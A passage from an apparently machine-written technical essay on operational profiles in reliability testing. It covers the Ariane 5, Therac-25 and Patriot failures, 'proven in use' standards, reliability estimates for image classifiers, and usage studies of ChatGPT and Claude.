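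The main advantage is that a change of profile affects only the measured rates, so the team can remeasure the same faults under customer B's profile without searching for them again. But the team still needs a profile for the measurement, and the extrapolation relies on undiscovered faults following the same pattern as the known ones. If the testers never tried a conference call, the list will contain no conference faults, and measuring the other faults under B's profile will not reveal any.

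## Reusing proven software under new conditions

Every method for carrying a result over to a new profile needs some tests of whatever the new users will do more often. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because nobody had run such tests on software reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number that grew too large.

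### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's direction and movement. The main computer uses these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Their design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Before launch, an alignment function in each unit works out which way is down and which is north, on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. Its results mean nothing after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had requested this more than ten years earlier, so that they could restart a countdown interrupted in its last few seconds without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the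 engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after main engine ignition the value exceeded that limit. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a twentieth of a second later.

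The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, began to break apart and, as designed, destroyed itself. The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and added protection to four. They did not protect all seven because they wanted to keep the unit's workload below 80 percent of its capacity. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they believed each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory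 data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

The unit shut down because its specification required it to do so after any software exception. According to the board, people in the Ariane programme tended to think only about random hardware failures, for which shutting down and switching to a spare makes sense. If each of two units has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on a flight, both will break on about one flight in a million. But two copies of the same program will fail together when they receive the same inputs, so the spare gave no protection.

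### Why Ariane 4's record could not help

In the input-domain model, the fault's failure region was the set of flights on which the horizontal bias passed its limit while the alignment function was running. The probability of such a flight was practically zero on Ariane 4, so 4,603 successful launches, or even a million, would have given no evidence about how the software behaved inside the region. The probability was close to one on Ariane 5's planned trajectory, so a single realistic simulation would probably have revealed the fault.

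A profile that listed only operations might not have revealed the change either. Both rockets aligned their platforms, measured their movement and reported it to the main computer. But those operations handled different values, so the engineers would have needed to include horizontal velocity as an environmental variable.

The supplier tested the unit rigorously for heat, vibration and similar conditions, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The Inquiry Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure.

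A second opportunity came when engineers simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to include the inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They regarded the units as already qualified and doubted that the test electronics could produce precise enough signals. The board accepted their technical arguments but thought it better to give up some precision and test the whole system together. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

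### Two other records that misled people

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. Its programmers had reused software from earlier models, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that could stop a dangerous beam whatever the software did, but the Therac-25 relied on software for many of these checks.

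In a 1993 paper on the Therac-25 accidents, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe a fault that appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. The machine could miss the correction and deliver the wrong kind of beam. This became more likely as operators gained experience and typed faster. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where students learning to use the machine had triggered it and blown fuses.

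The Therac-20 differs from Ariane 5 because its users did enter the failure region. The interlocks turned potential overdoses into blown fuses, and nobody recognised these as evidence of a dangerous software fault. The Therac-20's good safety record was therefore that of the software and interlocks combined.

In the third case, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found that the battery had been running for over 100 hours. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a slightly inaccurate value for one tenth. The resulting error grew to about a third of a second, enough to make the radar search for the Scud in the wrong place.

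The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown a noticeable loss of accuracy after eight hours, but Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Frequent resets during testing would hide this failure, as they would in the telephone program that slowly loses memory. The length of continuous operation is therefore part of the profile, even if the system does the same job throughout.

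### The dispute over Ariane 5

In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argue that the cause was a reuse error. They point out that the analysis of the horizontal bias was right for Ariane 4, but that the code did not state its assumptions. They recommend Design by Contract, a method in which each piece of code states the conditions it needs and the results it guarantees. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has this built in. With this method, the conversion routine would have stated a maximum horizontal bias. They thought reviewers would then probably have noticed that Ariane 5 exceeded it, and that automatic checks of the limit during testing might also have caught the error.

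Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that the programmers would have written the right condition, because they had considered the overflow improbable. The condition Jézéquel and Meyer suggested would have missed the fault, because it checked a number that was already an integer and the failure happened during the conversion. Even with a correct condition, reviewers would have needed the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification. Automatic checks during testing could not have helped, because no test used that trajectory.

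Checking the condition in flight would not have been enough either. Jézéquel and Meyer accepted that the programmers would probably have switched off such checks to save processor time. If the checks had stayed on, a violated condition would have raised an exception, and the unit was specified to shut down after any exception.

Jézéquel replied that his article with Meyer was much less ambitious than Garlington had supposed. In a 1998 University of Bielefeld paper, Peter Ladkin called the article's argument fundamentally mistaken and Garlington's criticism broadly correct. But he favoured a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's, which he reached by a different argument.

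Garlington argues convincingly against the claim that contracts would probably have saved the rocket. But a written limit would still have helped anyone who had the trajectory. The Inquiry Board also wanted the supplier to declare the unit's operating limits, and thought such declarations should be mandatory for all mission-critical equipment. A similar limit on continuous running time could have warned the Patriot's users, if somebody had known what the limit should be.

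Another diagnosis is that the fault lay in how the rocket's parts worked together. Engineers responsible for the whole system could have stopped the alignment function at lift-off, which would have prevented this failure even with the conversion unprotected. They could also have let the unit keep sending its best estimates after an exception. This would have given some protection against other software faults too, although estimates from a faulty program can be wrong. The board recommended both changes.

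The simplest diagnosis is that the team used the software in a way it had never tested. Jézéquel and Meyer resisted this explanation because nobody can test everything and only a launch is completely realistic. They are right in general, but the missing test here was of the planned flight, and engineers could have run it on the ground. A great advantage of such a test is that nobody needs to suspect the horizontal bias in advance. It would not have covered a trajectory the team failed to anticipate, so written limits and safer exception handling would still have been worthwhile.

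### What "proven in use" requires

Safety standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, allow engineers to use a component's service record as evidence for a new system. This is called a "proven in use" argument. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that such arguments always combine evidence of successful operation, from a different system or environment, with a further argument that connects this evidence to the new situation.

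Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a reused component must have a restricted and clearly specified function. The evidence must come from a particular configuration, so a team can't simply add together the service hours of several versions. The team must show that dangerous faults are sufficiently unlikely, and that the previous conditions of use matched the new ones or were sufficiently close. The standard equates conditions of use with the operational profile, which covers anything that could trigger a fault in the component's design, including the environment, the functions performed, the connections to other systems and the behaviour of human operators.

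If the conditions differ at all, the team must analyse the effect of the differences and support the analysis with tests. Assessors have to compare the two uses factor by factor and decide which differences matter, because IEC 61508 does not give a formula for how similar the conditions must be.

Ariane 5's inertial units would have failed a comparison that included the trajectory. But the project partners had decided that the trajectory did not need to be in the specification, so they might have left it out of the comparison too. An assessor who knew every factor that could trigger a fault would already know a great deal about the faults. The rule therefore gives less protection against differences that engineers have overlooked than against those they recognise as important.

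ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, sets numerical limits. For the most demanding of its safety classes, the team must show with 70 percent confidence that potentially dangerous incidents occur less than once in a billion hours. With no incidents, this requires

ln(1/0.3) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 billion hours

A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would take three years to accumulate the required 1.2 billion hours. At 95 percent confidence, the requirement would be 3.0 billion hours. Unreported incidents would weaken the figure, and the hours would provide no evidence about a condition that none of those cars encountered.

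Similarly, European railway regulators have accepted systems as "globally at least equivalent" to existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that such rules don't specify how much weight to give the old evidence. In practice, they argue, people tend to accept all of it, which can make a team overconfident, or reject all of it, which can force the team to repeat years of expensive testing.

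### How far past operation can support a prediction

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much future operation a safe record supports when conditions stay the same. Their main example is autonomous vehicles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. They therefore ask only how likely the vehicles are to get through the next stretch of operation without an accident.

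The calculation starts with P, the assessor's confidence before operation begins that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability q per demand. Suppose m demands have passed without a failure. The probability that the next n will also succeed is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ⁺ⁿ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ]

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, the worst value is neither very large nor very small.

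For example, if P is 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the probability of no failure in the future period is 94 percent in the worst case, where a fault had about a 69 percent chance of staying hidden so far. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires a P of about 0.92. Most of the confidence in the result therefore comes from the initial value of P. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that careful development does not guarantee a high P. They cite Ariane 5 and early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

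A growing fleet uses up the supported period faster. Suppose five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without an accident. With P at 0.92, this record supports 95 percent confidence in another 600 vehicle-months without an accident. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use up that period, but if ten new vehicles joined every month, the fleet would use it up in about ten months. If no accident happens, the company can then use the new record to extend the period. A single accident reduces the confidence to zero, because the method relies on the possibility that the system has no dangerous faults.

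The method also requires past and future demands to have the same distribution. Bishop and colleagues give the example that summer driving is a poor basis for predictions about winter driving. For a changed environment, they point to other methods, including the largest-ratio bound described earlier. If no class of demand becomes more than twice as common, that bound roughly halves the supported period, from five times the length of past operation to two and a half times. For Ariane 5 the ratio had no upper limit, so Ariane 4's flights would have supported no future operation.

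If an assessor has good reason to think that the new environment is safer, treating the old record as though it came from the new environment is cautious. Because the assessor usually can't be certain, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add a probability that the new environment is no worse. In their example, an autonomous vehicle that has driven in a city in winter is now driving there in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer. The assessor is also 80 percent confident, for each season, that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 per scenario.

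The claim is that the summer failure probability is at most 0.001. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report a confidence of 0.844 in this claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the confidence to about 0.899. They say these are the lowest values consistent with the assessor's beliefs, but the following set of possibilities fits all three beliefs and gives a lower value.

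| Probability beforehand | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |

With the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer successes, these possibilities give a confidence of only 0.847. The worst case for the summer scenarios alone is 0.827, so the winter record adds about two percentage points instead of five or six. The main reason is the second row, in which the vehicle always fails in winter but hardly ever in summer. The first winter success rules out this possibility, which also removes some of the assessor's original confidence about summer. The possibility is absurd, and an assessor could exclude it with another assumption, but the three stated beliefs allow it.

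A more practical difficulty is justifying the 90 percent, because a count of adverse scenarios includes only the conditions that somebody has already classified as adverse. Summer might have less rain but more low sun, and a vehicle whose cameras handle glare badly could perform worse in summer despite the lower count. The Ariane partners would presumably have expressed high confidence that the new trajectory was no worse for the inertial units, since they had agreed that the specification did not need to include it.

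## Operational profiles for image classifiers

Ariane 5's engineers could have compared the old and new conditions of use by checking one number, the rocket's horizontal velocity. Such a comparison is much harder for an image classifier. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them will make the classifier fail.

An image classifier assigns each image to one of several classes, such as "stop sign" or "parking sign". Its developers don't write rules for recognising a stop sign. They train a neural network by adjusting its many numerical settings until it gives the right label for most images in a large collection labelled by people. Every demand then asks for the same operation, so a list of operations would have one entry. The profile has to be a probability density over all possible images, and the input-domain sum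 becomes an integral:

θ(p) = ∫ p(x) F(x) dx

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, call this quantity the probability of misclassification per input.

A classifier can fail on images almost identical to ones it handles correctly. Dong and colleagues examined one image from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They searched for similar images and found one that the classifier mislabelled, although no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the pixels at random by up to 0.1, the classifier mislabelled about 42 percent of the resulting images.

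The oracle is usually a person who looks at the image and supplies the right label, which can be expensive. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital that wants to test a tumour classifier on its own patients. Scans are easy to collect, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may require a biopsy. They also argue that a single misclassified image hardly helps with debugging, because nobody can trace the mistake to a particular part of the network. Developers expect some mistakes, so it is more useful to estimate how often they will happen in a given setting.

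### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao and colleagues adapt the weighted sum that Brown and Lipow used for ordinary programs, but replace its classes of input with very small regions called cells. The method has four steps.

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same label. To choose the size, measure the smallest distance in the dataset between two inputs with different labels.
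2. Estimate each cell's share of use, p_i. A technique called kernel density estimation places a smooth hump over every recorded input and adds up the humps. The height at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's volume, gives p_i.
3. Estimate the chance of misclassification in the cell, θ_i, by running the classifier on random inputs from it and counting the wrong labels.
4. Combine the estimates: θ(p) = Σ p_i θ_i.

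The third step needs the right label for each cell. If all the data in a cell have the same label, testers use that label. If the labels conflict, they set θ_i to 1 to be cautious. If the cell is empty, they use the label the classifier gives most often in that cell.

The method assumes that the dataset represents actual use, that testers can estimate a safe cell size from it, and that each cell has only one right label. It also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely, that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, and that all the estimates of p_i and θ_i are independent. If these estimates are independent, testers can add the variances of the terms p_iθ_i to get a confidence bound for the total.

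### Results for points in a square

The main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the classifier must give it one of two labels, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The smallest distance between points with different labels was 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They also tried two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

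| Dataset | Cells | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens data, points are most common near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Weighting by use therefore raises the estimate by 64 percent.

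However, all three estimates are lower than the error on the test set, and for the sparse data the difference is almost tenfold. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness: small changes to an input seldom change the label. But if the test points came from the profile, as the method assumes, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of θ(p). A more likely explanation is the way the method labels empty cells. Suppose the classifier calls every point in an empty cell red when the right label is green. The method takes the majority label, red, as correct and estimates θ_i as 0 when the true value is 1. The assumption about random guessing rules this case out, but a developer would particularly want to know about areas where the classifier is consistently wrong.

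The confidence bounds also seem too tight. For the Siemens data, the 97.5 percent upper bound is 0.004899, only 0.2 percent above the estimate. The article gives the variance as 0.000004, which by its own formula should put the bound at about 0.0088. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is really a standard deviation. The calculation also adds the variances as though errors in different cells were independent, which is doubtful. The humps in the density estimate have a width setting of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in one cell's estimated share will be nearly the same in the cells around it. Adding the variances this way makes the total look more certain than it is.

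### Why images need a different method

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. Dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, and almost all of them would be empty. Density estimation also fails in so large a space, because hardly any image has others close enough to indicate how common similar images are. Wider humps would overlap more but would also blur the differences the profile is meant to describe.

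Both versions of the method therefore first compress the images with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and to reconstruct an approximate image from them. Each MNIST image becomes 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image becomes 16, and testers estimate the density of these numbers instead of the pixels. The 2021 version divides the compressed space into cells and tests only the most used ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10.

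Dong and colleagues instead reconstruct an image from each compressed one and define a region of small pixel changes around it. They choose k regions at random and calculate

θ(p) ≈ Σ w_i θ_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the estimated usage density for region i. Mistakes inside a region can be extremely rare, so they estimate θ_i as a product of larger probabilities. A chance of one in a million, for example, can be broken into six successive steps with a chance of one in ten each.

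The table gives the results for ordinary classifiers and for "adversarially trained" ones, whose training images the developers had altered to provoke mistakes.

| Classifier | Error on test set | Estimate in 2021 | Dong and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.0212 | not given | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.085 | 0.234 | 0.315 |
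| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.163 | not given | 0.097 |

The two estimates for the ordinary MNIST classifier differ by a factor of 77, although both articles give the same training and test errors for it. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier does better on the test set, but the adversarially trained one does better by the new estimate. The better choice for a customer depends on whether real photographs contain random noise as large as the noise in the regions. If the photographs resemble the unaltered test images, the ordinary classifier makes about half as many mistakes.

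The weights may also count the frequency of common images twice. If the dataset represents use and testers choose regions from it with equal probability, as the description implies, common kinds of image already supply more regions, and weighting by density counts their frequency again. Suppose two equally varied kinds of image make up 90 and 10 percent of use. The weighted average gives the rarer kind a share of 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2 percent instead of 10. A plain average, which Dong and colleagues calculate only for comparison, would give the right shares.

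Reconstructed images may also be easier to classify than real ones, because the autoencoder blurs unimportant detail. It seems unwise to use either set of MNIST figures to predict failures in use, though the method may still help to compare how well classifiers cope with noise.

### The underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues applied their method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its object detector must recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, gas tanks and the cage where the vehicle docks. They first worked out how a wrong label could cause harm. For example, if the vehicle misidentifies an asset, its path planner may bring it too close to that asset. They suggest basing the safety target on how well human divers and remote operators perform, but note that there are few records of their performance.

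They collected images from many simulated missions, compressed each one from 196,608 numbers to 8, and used regions in which each pixel could change by up to 0.06. To avoid ambiguous labels, they removed images that contained more than one object. The estimated profile was fairly flat, so the weighted and plain averages were similar. Adversarial training lowered the estimated chance of misclassification, but it also lowered the detector's average precision on the test set from 0.917 to 0.854. Average precision penalises both missed objects and false detections.

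The precision score fell from 0.993 to 0.938 for the gas tank, but from 0.911 to 0.715 for the docking cage. A vehicle that docks often could therefore do worse with the supposedly more reliable detector. In a second study, with a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the average score from 0.988 to 0.801. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss can make a classifier less reliable overall.

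The underwater study shows that engineers can carry out the whole procedure, from identifying hazards to producing an estimate for the classifier. Both the missions and the images were simulated, so the study can't show whether the estimate is accurate for use at sea.

### Estimating accuracy with fewer labels

A simpler approach is to collect unlabelled images from actual use and treat the collection as the profile. Testers choose a random sample, pay people to label it and count the classifier's mistakes, without estimating a density. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about 3 percentage points. Several teams have tried to get the same precision from fewer labels.

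Testers can group images by the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. Li and colleagues put the most confident 80 percent of images in one group, the next 10 percent in a second and the last 10 percent in a third. They drew 20 percent of the tests from the first group and 40 percent from each of the other two, then weighted the results by each group's true share of the images. For three classifiers trained on normal MNIST data, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of simple random sampling.

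They then trained classifiers on data with some labels swapped, for example with every 8 labelled as 0 and every 0 as 8. These classifiers were confidently wrong, and the variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling. If confidence reveals nothing about accuracy, we would expect

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

times the variance, so the results suggest that confidence had become almost useless as a guide. The same could happen to any classifier that meets unfamiliar images, which is when testing matters most.

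Li and colleagues' main method instead uses the network's last hidden layer, the stage just before its final decision. It looks for a sample in which this layer's outputs have nearly the same distribution as in the whole collection. It starts with 30 random images, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that makes the two distributions most alike. In 20 experiments with handwritten digits, photographs and a program that steers a car, the estimate's variance was between 0.375 and 0.708 times that of random sampling. On average, testers needed about half as many labels for the same precision.

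In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) also wanted the labelled images to include many that the classifier got wrong, so that developers could learn from the mistakes. Their method usually favours images that the classifier seems likely to get wrong, judging by low confidence, distance from the training data, or a combination of the two. It makes the other 20 percent of its choices completely at random. It then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection, much as the importance sampling described earlier does.

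The methods were compared on five classifiers, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. In the last three columns of the table, a precision above 1 means the method did better than random sampling.

| Dataset and true accuracy | Mistakes found by random sampling | Mistakes found using confidence | Precision using confidence | Precision using the combination | Precision of Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
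| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 7.9 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

According to the article's abstract, its method finds 5 to 30 times as many mistakes, with precision close to that of existing methods. In the table, using confidence as the guide finds between 2.3 and 23 times as many mistakes as random sampling, but the estimate is less precise for all five classifiers. The combined guide finds fewer mistakes but is more precise for three of the five. Li and colleagues' method was less precise than random sampling for three classifiers, so their saving of half the labels did not carry over reliably. With only 30 repetitions, differences of less than about a factor of two could be due to chance.

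Even the most accurate classifier in these experiments mislabelled nearly 1 percent of images. With random sampling, showing that a classifier is much more reliable than that would take far more than 200 labels. By the zero-failure calculation described earlier, 200 images without a mistake show only that the failure rate is below 2.3 percent, at 99 percent confidence.

### What the 2026 studies add

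Newer results are also mixed. The 2026 paper *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* compares two estimators, AT and RS. These apparently stand for active testing, which selects images expected to be informative, and random sampling. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the typical error fell from 0.089 with 20 labels to 0.074 with 80 for AT, and from 0.098 to 0.050 for RS. The error of RS fell about as quickly as theory predicts, but that of AT fell much less, which suggests that AT's estimates were biased.

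*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeated earlier comparisons on language models that work with computer code, using 50 to 800 labels. Statistical sampling that spreads the tests over varied inputs gave the most reliable accuracy estimates, while methods that look for failures found them sooner. No method did best at both, although Guerriero and colleagues, working on a different kind of program, had argued that finding failures and estimating accuracy need not conflict. According to the study, simple random sampling may be preferable when it is accurate enough, because some of the other methods require extra processing of every input.

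*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop looking for failures. If a label costs c and finding a fault is worth v, testing stops when the estimated proportion of labels that reveal a fault falls below c/v. With labels at $1 and faults worth $20, that threshold is 5 percent. In the paper's experiments, testers found 65 to 84 percent of the faults with 9 to 31 percent of the labelling budget. The rule is sensible for debug testing, but it doesn't estimate θ(p). A search guided by confidence may stop finding faults because it has used up the low-confidence images, even though many confident mistakes remain.

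*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also treats the problem as estimating the average error over a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs. Even a very precise estimate describes only that pool, so its relevance to customers depends on how closely the pool matches the inputs they use.

### Whether test images represent use

Developers often collect training data with similar numbers of images in every class, because they want the classifier to do well on all of them. Customers seldom encounter the classes equally often. If a classifier mislabels 1 percent of images in nine classes and 20 percent in the tenth, its error rate is 2.9 percent on a balanced test set, but 10.5 percent for a customer who sees the tenth class half the time. Zhao argues more generally that public datasets are only a proxy for use until someone establishes how the two are related.

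Operational testing still works for classifiers if the sample comes from actual use. The proportion of wrong labels in the sample estimates θ(p) even if nobody can describe the profile, and collecting the images is often cheap. But use may change afterwards. Guerriero and colleagues argue that such a change is more likely to cause unexpected failures in a classifier than in ordinary software, because a classifier may not generalise well beyond its training data.

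The draws must also be independent, but successive frames of a video are nearly identical. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the frame in which an object first appears, so a thousand frames of one stop sign count as one test.

The assumption that one input can represent its neighbours is harder to defend. Testers can reasonably assume that two almost identical photographs should have the same label, but not that the classifier will label both correctly, as the CIFAR-10 example showed. (Language models have a similar problem with small changes in wording.) Testers cannot even be sure how large a cell can be and still have only one right label. They estimate its size from the closest pair of images with different labels, and collecting more data may reduce that distance but cannot increase it. Testers of ordinary programs often run one case from each group of similar inputs, but for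 a classifier they need many random images from each group.

Broader categories can still help if testers sample properly within them. For the underwater vehicle, a team could list the six objects and a few levels of lighting and water clarity, estimate how often each combination occurs, and label a random sample from each. The result would be a list much like Musa's, with categories people can recognise and count. If the vehicle moved to murkier water, the team could reweight the results, as long as the original tests included enough murky images. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also divides operation into such slices, and suggests that assessors base their initial beliefs on earlier evidence about the same classifier in the same configuration and slice, or on sufficiently comparable classifiers.

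## How the use of language models is measured

A team testing an underwater vehicle can list the six objects the vehicle must recognise, but people can ask a language model for almost anything they can put into words. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to produce a suitable reply to the text it receives. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots built on such models. Other companies' programs can also send requests directly to the models through an application programming interface (API).

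According to Zhao, a profile for a language model should cover users' intentions, languages, expertise and earlier conversations, along with the documents they supply and the conditions under which the model looks up information. Published studies of use cover some of these factors.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. No person read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then put each message into one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. The last row of the table combines two topics, and its figure is what remains after subtracting the others.

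| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Self-expression and other | 7% | 11% |

The total variation distance (defined earlier) between the two columns is 0.19, so about 19 percent of use moved between topics in a year. If each topic's failure probability stayed the same, and the model failed 10 percentage points more often on the least reliable topic than on the most reliable one, this shift could have changed the overall failure probability by up to 1.9 percentage points with no change to the model.

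Work-related messages fell from 47 to 27 percent of use between June 2024 and June 2025, mainly because existing users changed their habits. But total use grew almost sixfold, so work messages still rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. The failure rate depends on the share of each kind of use, but working out how many failures support staff have to deal with requires the message counts.

The sample covers only consumer accounts. It excludes business, enterprise and education plans, and therefore many organisations that might want a guaranteed failure rate. It also excludes people who opted out of having their messages used for training, who gave their age as under 18, or who had not logged in.

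Sampling one message per conversation also gives long conversations too little weight when the goal is to count messages. If half of all conversations are single questions and half are programming sessions with nine messages each, programming accounts for 50 percent of conversations but 90 percent of messages. A profile therefore has to state whether it counts conversations or messages.

### Anthropic's reports and the public collections

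Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study conversations. According to Chatterji and colleagues, Clio uses automated classifiers to sort large collections of them into thousands of topics. Anthropic's regular Economic Index reports also match conversations to O*NET, a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation.

Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of the index, sampled a million conversations from one week in February. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on the Claude.ai website. OpenAI's study, by Chatterji and colleagues, put programming at 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages. They compared this with an earlier figure of 33 percent for Claude and thought the two products had different kinds of users. They also noted that the 33 percent figure counted only conversations that might involve a task from somebody's job.

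Anthropic (2026) added a classification of conversations by output in the June edition. The main output was an explanation in 17 percent of conversations, a document or report in 15 percent, and guidance in 11 percent. This edition covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, and compares them with Claude Code, a programming tool that can carry out many steps by itself.

Outside researchers rely on conversations that users have agreed to share. WildChat, for example, contains conversations with a third-party chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. *ShareChat* (2025) compares five chatbots, using a language model to assign topics. In its sample, seeking information made up 63.3 percent of requests to Perplexity, a chatbot designed for search, compared with 34.2 percent for ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT never rose above about 24 percent during its study. The two studies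 used different samples and classifiers, so the gap may be weak evidence of how typical ChatGPT users behave.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, analyses conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its monthly trends leave out months with fewer than 20 conversations. Even with 20 independent conversations, the estimated share of a topic whose true share is 30 percent would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

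### How the studies compare with Musa's levels

The studies supply parts of most of the levels in Musa's procedure.

| Musa's level | What usage studies supply | What a tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Separate figures for consumer products and the API | Shares for each company that builds on the model |
| Users | Age, education, occupation, country, experience | What each group asks for, in detail |
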